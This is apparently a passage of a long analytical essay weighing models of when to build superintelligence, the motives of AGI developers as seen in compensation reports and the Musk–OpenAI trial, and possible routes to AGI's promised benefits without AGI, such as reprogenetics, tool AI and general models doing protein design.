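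Even a little concern for future people changes the results. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live for about 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they considered only themselves. This small sacrifice lengthens the delay by more than an alternative that gives everyone 100 years instead of 40 does.

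In Jones's model, valuing the future more doesn't always make people more cautious. In one example he lowers the discount rate almost as far as the equations allow and supposes that AI brings infinite consumption. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk drops to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but rises to 91% if AI halves it, because every future generation would live longer. If mortality were going to halve anyway, the same equations would give about 0.3%. So for people who care most about the distant future, whether an alternative exists could matter more than anything else in the calculation. The 91% figure depends heavily on the example's fixed birth rate, which means that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

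Bostrom replied to his critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it's worth knowing what each part implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. This is probably true, but governments may still care a little about posterity, and the reader's calculation requires no more than that.

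A related objection is that by counting healthy years, the model overlooks living people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Other readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* credit this objection to Jan Kulveit, who works on AI risk. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours haste. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

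One LessWrong reader objected that Bostrom offers a false choice. The reader took him to assume that people must either build superintelligence, which can solve almost any problem, or give up hope of becoming wiser and more capable. The reader thought that other technology, including AI without full generality or autonomy, could deliver very ambitious benefits. Another reader pointed out that Bostrom gives eight detailed scenarios for the speed of safety research but never estimates how likely life extension is without superintelligence, although he says that it could greatly change the best date for building superintelligence.

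The charge is only partly fair, since Bostrom does model the effect of lower mortality. But the missing probability matters, because even an uncertain alternative lowers the risk worth accepting. Suppose there were a 10% chance that medicine would soon give everyone 1,400 years without AGI, and otherwise people had their usual 40. Their life expectancy without AGI would be 176 years, and the break-even risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 87%. That 10% chance would lower the break-even risk more than the certainty of living another 100 years. With a 50% chance, the break-even risk would be 49%.

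Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people after death, would be a good way to lengthen the timeline that is best for people now alive. He added that progress in longevity medicine has so far been slow, but gave no numbers. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. Much of this disagreement therefore depends on whether such medicine is feasible without AGI.

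Some critics reject the way both models treat catastrophe. One reader noted that, on Bostrom's definition, a 97% chance of extinction is equivalent to certainly killing 97% of humanity so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would find that deal monstrous, and extinction is arguably worse because nobody would survive to have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk under the given assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. Jones acknowledges that his own model also treats the two cases as equivalent, and says that treating them differently could lead to more caution.

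### From the argument to what people do

Both models calculate what a person with certain values and beliefs should choose, but few people appear to choose that way. Haggstrom expects that if someone asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most would reject the question as absurd rather than accept even 1%. Another LessWrong reader observed that most people don't prioritize extreme longevity and tend to see the desire for it as selfish. If so, an alternative can't lower the risk such people would accept for longer lives, because they already accept none.

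The models may fit the people building AGI even less well. Bostrom says in a footnote that some may have their own reasons to speed it up, such as glory, profit or influence. He also says that nobody fully controls the timing, which depends largely on technical difficulty and on investment driven by intense competition.

Bostrom's basic rule compares launching with a world in which nobody launches, and a better alternative makes that world more attractive. But a company that expects a rival to launch next year can't choose that world, so it could fully believe in the alternative and still see no reason to slow down. If it holds back, its staff and customers still face whatever risk the rival creates, and 60 extra years from ordinary medicine are of no use to them if the rival's system kills everyone.

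## The view that money, status and power drive the work

Benson-Tilsen expects that another way to get the benefits of AGI would slow its development only a little, because many of the people building it presumably want money, power or status. A stronger version of this view holds that the benefits never motivated the people with the most influence over the pace of AGI. In this version, they work for rewards that a cancer cure from elsewhere would not affect, and they talk about cures because the public likes them. If someone else supplied the cures, they would carry on and talk instead about national security or the danger of leaving AGI to a rival.

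The view doesn't require every researcher to be selfish. If some idealists left, a rich company could replace them with people who came for the pay, as long as enough able people wanted the jobs.

If money, status and power drive the work, the builders' stated reasons should change more readily than the work itself. OpenAI's history fits this. Elon Musk, who helped found the company in 2015, told a jury that it began as a nonprofit because he worried about safety and didn't want companies like Google to have sole control of AI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). By 2023 OpenAI was promising abundance, and by 2026 a personal AGI for everyone, but it pursued AGI the whole time. This pattern is weak evidence, though, because the reasons don't conflict and a company can sincerely add new ones as its technology improves.

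### What the work pays

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire its competitors' best researchers for a new superintelligence team. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collected the reported offers. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old, agreed to $250 million over four years, including up to $100 million in the first year. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, received an offer that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years.

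These figures come from newspaper reports, and some of the people involved dispute them. A Meta spokesman called the report about Tulloch "inaccurate and ridiculous". Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office, said the story that each had received a $100 million signing bonus was "fake news". Meta tended to pay more in shares than in cash, so the value of a package depended on the company's share price.

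Less famous staff earn far less but are still very well paid. In August 2026, Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Some applicants were reportedly spending more than $4,000 on private coaching for the interviews.

Anthropic's staff have made much more money from shares than from salaries. Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, reported that in February 2026 the company offered to buy shares from current and former employees, which let them turn shares into cash while it was still private. The offer valued Anthropic at about $350 billion. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By then its 5,300 employees held shares worth about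 $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. The average is a poor guide to what a recent recruit owns, because at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more. The seven co-founders had about $19.9 billion each.

Most of this wealth was still on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 results. The founders face restrictions for up to a year.

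Someone who holds $44 million in Anthropic shares loses no money when a university laboratory cures a cancer, unless investors expected Anthropic to sell that cure. To that extent, the financial motive supports the view that another source of cures would have little effect on how fast AGI is built. But money may motivate people less once they have it. From 2027, many of Anthropic's staff will be able to sell enough shares to retire, and those who stay will presumably have a further reason to work, which may be to make more money.

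### The people who refused

Many researchers turned Meta down. TechSpot's *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers* reported that Meta approached dozens of people at Thinking Machines, and that Tulloch and his colleagues all declined. The offers ranged from $200 million to more than $1 billion, and TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) suggested that they probably refused because of the start-up's mission. Amodei said that many of his employees had also rejected Meta's offers of $100 million, and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", Meta's chief executive. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, added that Anthropic had not raised salaries to keep them.

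Amodei credited the company's mission for the refusals, but he had an obvious interest in doing so, and staying was also a good investment. *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Anthropic was then close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion. Its value rose almost ninefold in the next 16 months. An employee who owned $11 million of its shares in the summer of 2025 would have had nearly $100 million at the flotation, before allowing for new shares issued in between. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2025, so refusing still involved some financial risk. Employees could have refused because they believed in the mission, because they expected the shares to rise, or both.

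Some of the refusals didn't last. Tulloch changed his mind and joined Meta a few months later, as *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reported. In January 2026 three more members of the founding team at Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quoted a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff, who said the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration with the direction of the start-up's products, though this had eased by then. Kahn and Goldman also suggested that researchers may have wanted more computer chips than a young company could get. This motive is different from pay, since a researcher who only wanted to answer scientific questions would want the chips too.

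All these people were choosing between companies that build advanced AI, so their choices don't show whether they would leave the field if ordinary medicine could provide the cures. Someone who refuses Meta because they believe in Anthropic's approach to safety has shown that money isn't everything to them, but they might still stay in AI in that case. Tulloch might have left, even though he moved to Meta.

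### Staff who plan to give the money away

Some people who have become rich from AI say they don't intend to keep most of the money. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. But as *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out, Anthropic described the pledges in its filing with the regulator as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They have no legal force, and the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom. If they keep their word, each will still have about $4 billion.

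The employees' scheme is further along. About half the staff take part, and Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. By one estimate, staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that charities were preparing for the money but did not expect it soon. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

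Even if every donor follows through, their generosity doesn't make them easier to persuade with a plan for cures. An employee who means to spend their fortune on fighting malaria needs the company to do well, whether or not its AI discovers a drug. If someone else defeated malaria first, the employee could give the money to another cause. So a financial motive can be entirely unselfish and still remain when the main public argument for AGI no longer applies.

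Anthropic's managers seem to worry that money attracts the wrong people. Fore describes a report that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy. The question probably can't identify people who care mainly about money, because anyone who has paid for coaching will know what the interviewer wants to hear. But the company would have little reason to ask it if everyone came for the mission.

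### Brockman's journal and the OpenAI trial

In the spring of 2026, a trial in California revealed private evidence about the motives of OpenAI's founders. Musk had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission and enriching themselves.

Much of the evidence came from a journal that Brockman kept in 2017, while the founders were discussing whether to set up a for-profit company. In one entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, dates the entry to September, while Local News Matters dates it to August. Roytburg also quotes a later entry, in which Brockman wrote that it "would be nice to be making the billions". These notes are better evidence of motive than a speech or a company blog post, because Brockman wasn't writing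 them to persuade anybody.

Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money to get it. He said that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given the other $29 billion back to the nonprofit, Brockman conceded that he had not.

Brockman denied that the stake conflicted with his duty to humanity and said the money had always been an afterthought, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He pointed out that the nonprofit's own stake was worth as much as $200 billion and that OpenAI was helping to speed up research on Alzheimer's disease.

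The journal shows that Brockman wanted to be rich, but not that he wanted this more than building AGI. *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which OpenAI published in its own defence in January 2026, contains longer extracts. In November 2017, Brockman's first choice was a for-profit company with a suitable control structure, his second was a well-funded nonprofit, and his third was quitting to do "our own thing". He also wrote that he and his colleague Ilya Sutskever preferred the nonprofit to joining Musk's car company, Tesla. OpenAI chose which passages to publish, so the selection may favour him. Still, the extracts suggest that he would have accepted a smaller chance of a fortune to keep the project independent, and they contain no sign that he considered giving up on AGI.

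Altman's work is harder to explain by pay alone. Fortune (2023) reported that he at first chose not to own any of OpenAI so that most of its board would have no financial interest in the company. But running the company still gave him influence and fame.

Each side at the trial claimed to be committed to the mission and accused the other of greed. Musk testified that his co-founders had really wanted "as much shareholder ownership as possible". Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk had founded a for-profit competitor, xAI, and admitted in court that it carries the same kind of safety risk he saw in other for-profit AI companies. Both sides therefore had a commercial reason to make the other look bad.

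A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. The jury therefore never had to decide whether the founders had betrayed the mission, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explained. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

### Control and status

The founders' arguments in 2017 were about control as well as money. One proposal would have given Musk a bare majority of the shares in a new company and four of the 12 seats on its board, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever one seat each. Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly as other investors joined. In OpenAI's account, he said he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it before, and he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. The talks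 ended when the others refused.

OpenAI's founders were suspicious of one another. In a September 2017 email that is now in the court record, Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk that his terms could let him use AGI to become a dictator. In the same email, they told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. If close colleagues couldn't tell after almost two years of working with him, outsiders are unlikely to find out from interviews.

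People may want control either to rule over others or to stop someone else from ruling. A cure for Alzheimer's disease from another source would achieve neither aim.

The journal also contains an example of pride. Musk had told Brockman that OpenAI would never raise the billions it needed as a nonprofit. Brockman wrote afterwards that if they succeeded, they would have shown Musk that "we can outperform him even at something he's great at". Wanting to outperform Musk is an ordinary reason to work hard, and it has nothing to do with what AGI would do for the sick.

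In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI based on hundreds of interviews, the journalist Karen Hao argues that the company's mission may have begun as sincere idealism but has become a formula for gathering power. In her analysis, the mission attracts talented people with its grand ambition, helps the company raise capital and fend off regulation, and is so vague that its leaders can reinterpret it whenever their plans change.

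Hao's account partly supports the view that the builders would find another excuse, since people who can reinterpret their mission at will could probably carry on without one of its promises. But it also implies that the promises matter. If the mission helps OpenAI hire people and keep regulators away, a less attractive mission should make both harder, whatever the company's leaders want for themselves.

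### The belief that someone worse will build it

People can also build AGI because they are afraid of it. They reason that somebody will build it anyway, that the outcome depends on who does, and that they would do it more responsibly than the likely alternative. Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed, in a May 2015 email to Musk that also came out through the lawsuit. He wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

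Others later applied the same reasoning to OpenAI. Amodei left it partly because he thought it wasn't focusing enough on safety, and he helped found Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei now admits to struggling to balance safety against commercial pressure at Anthropic. Musk founded xAI after losing confidence in OpenAI's leaders. Google thus gained three rivals, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each with a founder who distrusted an existing developer, and each new company gave the others another competitor.

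Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for Musk that until scientists work out how to make AI safe, "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". He also said that a few companies that moved first might come to control most of the world's economic activity, so both fear and greed give companies a reason to race.

The argument has two weaknesses. Nearly everyone who makes it concludes that they are the responsible one, and they can't all be right. It also assumes that if somebody will eventually build AGI, nobody can affect when. Carl Tobias, a law professor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), said that AI would probably continue "even if it isn't OpenAI". He may well be right, but if a leading company stopped, the others might take longer to reach AGI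 without its discoveries and competitive pressure.

A credible plan for getting AGI's promised benefits another way would do little to change the mind of one person who is building AGI to keep a rival from controlling it, because the rival would still be at work. The plan could have more effect if many people came to believe in it at once. If Google's researchers and shareholders lost interest in AGI, for instance, a company that existed to keep AGI out of Google's hands would have less reason to hurry. This motive therefore depends more on the promised benefits than the wish for money does, but it would probably be among the last to weaken, because each company would wait for evidence that the others had slowed down.

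### Curiosity

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), an article for *The New Yorker*, describes a conversation in which Geoffrey Hinton told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The phrase echoes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the hydrogen bomb that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it.

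Hinton's statement is some of the best evidence that people's private motives for working on AI can differ from the public case for it. The statement didn't flatter him, and he explicitly set the usual arguments aside. Even if there had been a better way to find new medicines, that would have given him no reason to stop working on AI.

But Hinton's concern about the dangers of AI eventually outweighed his curiosity, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about them. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He had changed his estimate of how soon AI might become more intelligent than people. He was also 75, with most of his discoveries behind him, so a younger researcher might find it harder to walk away.

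Curiosity is at least easier to redirect than rivalry. A researcher who loves hard problems might be happy with one in biology or mathematics, if it came with similar resources and colleagues. Hinton's case suggests that cures found by another laboratory wouldn't satisfy such a researcher, because he would miss the pleasure of finding them himself.

### Why selfish builders may still need the promise

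The evidence shows that money, control, pride and curiosity all play a part. The promised benefits may play one too, because most people have several reasons for what they do, and a minor reason can still decide a close choice. Brockman could want a billion dollars and also want to help people with Alzheimer's disease. Someone already uneasy about the risks might leave a well-paid job if they stopped believing it did any good, even if the salary had always mattered more to them.

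Pay also explains less about what people choose to work on than its size suggests. A gifted programmer can earn a great deal in finance or ordinary software, so wanting a high salary doesn't by itself lead someone to AGI. This argument is weaker for the few people whom Meta offered hundreds of millions, since hardly any other employer pays that much, than for the thousands of engineers around them. Experiments on whether workers accept lower pay for work with a purpose give some idea of how many of those engineers might care about purpose.

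Cynical accounts of motive deserve as much suspicion as noble ones. OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Musk as a jealous competitor and Musk's lawyers portrayed Brockman as chasing a fortune, and each portrayal helped the side that made it. Outside critics may also prefer to believe that developers are greedy, because they then don't have to answer the argument about cures.

The most useful evidence about justification is a September 2017 call in which Musk, Brockman and Sutskever discussed how to turn OpenAI from a nonprofit into some kind of company. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground", and called this absolutely vital. Musk's opponents say he was then demanding majority ownership and full control. If they are right, Musk wanted money and power for himself but still thought the project needed a respectable reason.

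The founders believed they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, and the best researchers already had well-paid jobs elsewhere. A good reason for the work helps a company recruit such people and keep them working together. Fortune quotes Amodei on Anthropic's culture, and he is proud that "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". Staff who suspected that their colleagues had come only for the stock might be less willing to share ideas or accept a decision that cost them money.

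Without the promise of cures, the builders would probably find another excuse, but it might not work on everyone they need. Profit might satisfy an investor but not reassure a legislator worried about extinction. Rivalry with China might persuade an American official but put off a researcher from Beijing. The fear that someone worse will build AGI first depends on a believable villain, and it is awkward for whichever company is in the lead. The promise of cures appeals to almost everyone, which makes it hard to replace with any single argument.

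If the promise of cures persuaded fewer people and developers relied more on rivalry to justify their work, they might lose some supporters and still find it harder to slow down. Someone who wants AGI for its cures can accept a delay that makes a good outcome more likely, as Bostrom's model shows, but someone who wants to beat a rival is much less able to wait.

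## Whether the benefits can be had without AGI

People who would rather avoid AGI have suggested four ways to get its promised benefits without it: raising human intelligence, ordinary science and engineering, AI tools that fall short of AGI, and wider use of existing AI systems. These differ greatly in what they could deliver and how soon.

### More intelligent people

Raising human intelligence is the broadest of these routes but also the slowest. Benson-Tilsen thinks reprogenetics could make a future child likely to have a world-class intellect, but doctors can't yet carry out the steps it requires. They would need to produce a cell with far more helpful gene variants than a child would inherit by chance, perhaps by editing its DNA many times or selecting the best chromosomes. They would also need to turn such cells into healthy eggs or sperm, a process called in vitro gametogenesis. This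 is hard because DNA carries chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses, and an embryo with the wrong marks may not develop normally.

Benson-Tilsen believes biologists already know enough about which genes affect intelligence, because they can study so many living people. He thinks most of the remaining work is in stem-cell biology, where scientists can run many of the tests on animals. But one participant in a 2023 online discussion saw only weak evidence that today's genetic screening reduces the odds of rare diseases, and thought selecting for intelligence was a long way off.

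If reprogenetic techniques took 10 years to develop and the first children took 20 years to grow up, those children would start work around 2056. Benson-Tilsen rejects confident predictions that AGI will come soon, and in one illustration he assumes a 5% chance of it each year. At that rate, the chance that nobody had built AGI after 30 years would be 21%. At 10% a year, which he considers extremely aggressive, it would be 4%. He accepts that reprogenetics would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years.

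Making adults more intelligent would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Researchers could try drugs, brain implants, gene editing or stem cell transplants, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that any of these would be quicker without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Nobody knows which change to an adult brain would make it much more intelligent. Testing a treatment could take months or years and would provide only one result per volunteer. Adult brains are also much less able than children's brains to adapt to a change.

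Reprogenetics could lower children's risk of disease without new discoveries. Parents could use nearly the same techniques for this as for raising their children's intelligence, and Benson-Tilsen expects more people to want them for health than for intelligence. But this would not help a 60-year-old who already has heart disease. People alive today would have to wait for the more intelligent children to grow up and find a cure.

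### Ordinary science and engineering

In 2023 a writer using the name Max H listed reasons to hope that a few decades without AGI could be good, including solar and nuclear power, space travel, life extension, genetic engineering, new cities with their own rules, and taxes on land value. Max H said that some of the ideas were speculative and extremely unlikely to succeed on their own.

Energy is the strongest example of a benefit that may not require AGI. Hassabis expects AGI to find new sources of clean energy, but engineers have known how to build nuclear power stations for decades, and Max H argued that the remaining barriers are increasingly regulatory. AGI would remove those barriers only if it changed the minds of voters and officials. One reader objected that energy use causes only about three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions and that climate forecasts rely on carbon-capture methods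 that nobody has perfected. This is a good reason to doubt that cheap power would solve climate change, but it doesn't show that cheap power requires AGI.

The readers' objections about medicine were more serious. One pointed out that researchers can't easily improve a treatment for ageing by trial and error, because they have to wait most of a lifetime to see whether it works. Many enthusiasts measure substitutes such as blood chemistry, but nobody has proved that improving these makes people live longer. Another reader said that any small disturbance can lead to a fatal collapse in an old person. Thousands of factors affect one another in an ageing body, and this reader thought no human doctor could learn them all. The same reader argued that AGI could solve every other problem on the list, but that medicine would need superintelligence.

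Waiting for results would slow AGI's work too, as Amodei accepts. AI could avoid the wait if it could predict how a drug would affect a person over several decades. But the reader who raised the problem of trial and error didn't see why such predictions would necessarily require AGI, and thought a distant successor to AlphaFold would probably help a lot.

Other readers expected the world to run short of people with new ideas. As populations age and shrink, more of the remaining workers will have to care for the old. One reader thought Japan had become stuck with outdated technology for this reason. AGI appeals to these readers because the supply of ideas would no longer depend on the number of people. Their concern is reasonable for a world without advanced AI, but less so for one where each scientist has much better tools.

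The most pessimistic reader gave odds of 999 to 1 that, without AI, Max H would live no more than another 60 to 100 years. The reader expected those years to resemble the last 60, with more regulations and an older population. The forecast assumed that governments would ban AI before it became more than a toy. Max H replied that they didn't really disagree with most of the objections and also thought a good future would eventually need AGI. Max H and the critics differed mainly over how long people could wait for it.

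### AI tools that fall short of AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that people can have most of the benefits of advanced AI if they avoid the dangerous combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Autonomy is the ability to act independently, generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. He reserves the term AGI for a system that matches or exceeds the best humans in all three, a higher standard than most intellectual work requires. He thinks this combination makes people so effective that only a machine with all three properties could replace them completely, and that such a machine would also be very hard to control.

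Aguirre uses the term Tool AI for any system that doesn't combine autonomy, generality and high capability. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter from Keep The Future Human, he gives examples with only one of these properties each. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable at one task. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier. To prevent anyone from combining all three, he would cap the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI.

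He thinks humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. AI doesn't have to be a biologist to speed up biology, because biologists already exist, and millions of human researchers could achieve far more with better tools. This conflicts with Amodei's view that progress depends mostly on a few exceptionally talented people. If Amodei is right, tools will help mainly by making those few people more productive.

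Aguirre admits that curing every disease would take longer without AGI, and calls this a real cost, but doesn't estimate the delay. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years gives a rough idea of it. If tools only doubled the normal speed of research, the same progress would take 25 to 50 years, and many people who are now middle-aged would die first. Aguirre answers that people can still build AGI later, once they know how to make it safe, but can't undo a disaster.

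AlphaFold is the standard example of a narrow tool that produces important science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids, often almost as accurately as an experiment, and Google DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In a 2023 essay, the German novelist Karl von Wendt argued that an amazing future doesn't require AGI. He had tools like AlphaFold in mind. He recalls in *A song for a better future with AI* that he saw them as a middle way between halting AI and racing to build AGI, and thought they could achieve almost everything AGI could.

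But AlphaFold had unusual advantages. Its task, predicting a protein's shape, was clearly defined, and it could learn from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Much of medicine has no comparable data. For example, nobody has records of 100,000 treatments for ageing and how long the patients lived. Knowing a protein's shape is also only an early step towards a drug. Researchers still have to work out which protein to target, find a molecule that affects it and test that molecule on people. AlphaFold therefore shows that a narrow tool can solve a hard problem, but not that a set of such tools could cover the whole of medicine.

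Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, has proposed a broader tool called Scientist AI. It would be designed to explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own and take no actions. In Aguirre's terms, it would have generality and intelligence but little autonomy. A researcher could ask it which experiment would best distinguish between two theories of Alzheimer's disease. Answering that is much closer to a biologist's whole job than predicting a protein's shape. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Aguirre notes that the largest companies have instead been putting vast resources into systems that act autonomously.

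Someone can make a general tool like this behave like an autonomous agent by writing a program that carries out its answers and then asks it what to do next. Programmers were already doing this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Aguirre wants developers to guarantee the limits of any autonomous system by stating the probability of failure and justifying that figure, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. He hopes they will be able to prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always switch a system off. When he wrote, such proofs were possible only for short programs and simple properties, and he calls the aim very ambitious. He thinks society might be able to manage powerful tools, but he is not sure.

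### General models move into specialized work

Von Wendt's argument depends on narrow tools being good enough that scientists won't need general ones. In November 2026, OpenAI published some evidence against this in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. OpenAI tested whether the GPT-6 models, general systems that also write essays and software, could design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code.

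In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five human proteins. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs in its laboratory, and 35 of them, or 10.9%, showed signs of attaching to their targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reported that 18 of the 35 were for a single target and only one was for the hardest.

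Specialized models still did important parts of this experiment. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but a program called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids that would fold into them. Two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, then selected the designs most likely to work. The 10.9% success rate therefore reflects all four models, not GPT-6.2 alone.

In a second set of experiments, the model generated new amino-acid sequences for proteins whose structure was already known. Faisal reported that 85% of its designs worked for one target and 62% for another. The model also redesigned parts of antibodies, which the immune system uses to recognize invaders, and about two-thirds of the redesigned antibodies could still attach to their targets. These rates are much higher because the model started from a structure that already worked.

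The table compares OpenAI's models with specialized ones on four tasks. The figures for RFdiffusion, a specialized program for designing proteins, come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese-language report. Only the first row is based on laboratory tests.

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing small proteins that attach to a target | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialized help) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
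| Designing a protein around a required feature | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a protein's whole shape, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.38 (best unreleased model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The first row is a rough comparison because the two experiments used different sets of targets. OpenAI also warned that its models might have memorized some answers to the computer tests, since the structures were public. The last row is the most encouraging for supporters of narrow tools, because the general model is still far behind AlphaFold at predicting a protein's whole shape, which is AlphaFold's speciality.

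Other developers are also getting good results from broader models. Губайловский reports in the Russian-language *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками и уже бросили вызов* that new versions of Claude predicted the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins more accurately than specialized models. Researchers in Shanghai and at Tsinghua University built a single model for proteins and ordinary text to replace separate models for separate tasks (*AMix-2*, 2026).

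The boundary between specialized and general models is becoming less clear. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a protein model that OpenAI made with a start-up working on ageing. The model is specialized, but it improved predictably with more data and computing power, as general language models do. Developers of narrow tools may therefore keep depending on methods that also improve general models.

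If this trend continues, scientists who follow von Wendt's middle way and use only narrow tools will give up more and more. Aguirre's proposal has less of this problem because it allows a general and highly capable model as long as people direct its work. Researchers directed GPT-6.2 in plain language, and could specify where a protein should attach and how many coils it should contain. But a model like this already has two of Aguirre's three properties, so a developer would only need to add autonomy to reach the combination he fears.

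None of this has produced a medicine yet. OpenAI published no data on how strongly the new proteins attach to their targets or whether they are toxic, and it next plans to test whether the proteins do anything useful once attached. General models may be overtaking narrow ones at designing molecules, but design is an early stage of drug development, and drugs designed by either kind of model still need slow testing on patients.

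### Using today's AI more widely

Another possibility is to stop making AI more capable and spread the use of existing systems. Aguirre comes close to this when he writes that people have "only scratched the surface" of what current systems can do. He expects that if governments capped computing power, companies would make smaller systems better and more specialized, and the industry would still be enormous. Max H likewise encouraged people to work for start-ups and established companies that use existing AI to automate ordinary business.

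A great advantage of this route is that its benefits could begin immediately. Much of what OpenAI promised in 2023, such as help for everyone with almost any mental task, depends on giving people access to good systems and teaching people to use them well. But halting development would also leave AI's current limits in place. If today's models can't plan a research programme as well as a leading biologist, wider use won't change that, although it would give the biologist more time for research.

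The difficulty is deciding which systems count as today's. Aguirre thought that society could probably manage tools as powerful as the best ones of March 2025. A halt at that point would have prevented the GPT-6 models and their protein designs. Each new generation makes stopping seem a smaller sacrifice, because people would keep more abilities, but the systems they keep would also be more dangerous. Brockman believes OpenAI has already built AGI, so by some definitions it may be too late to stop short of it.

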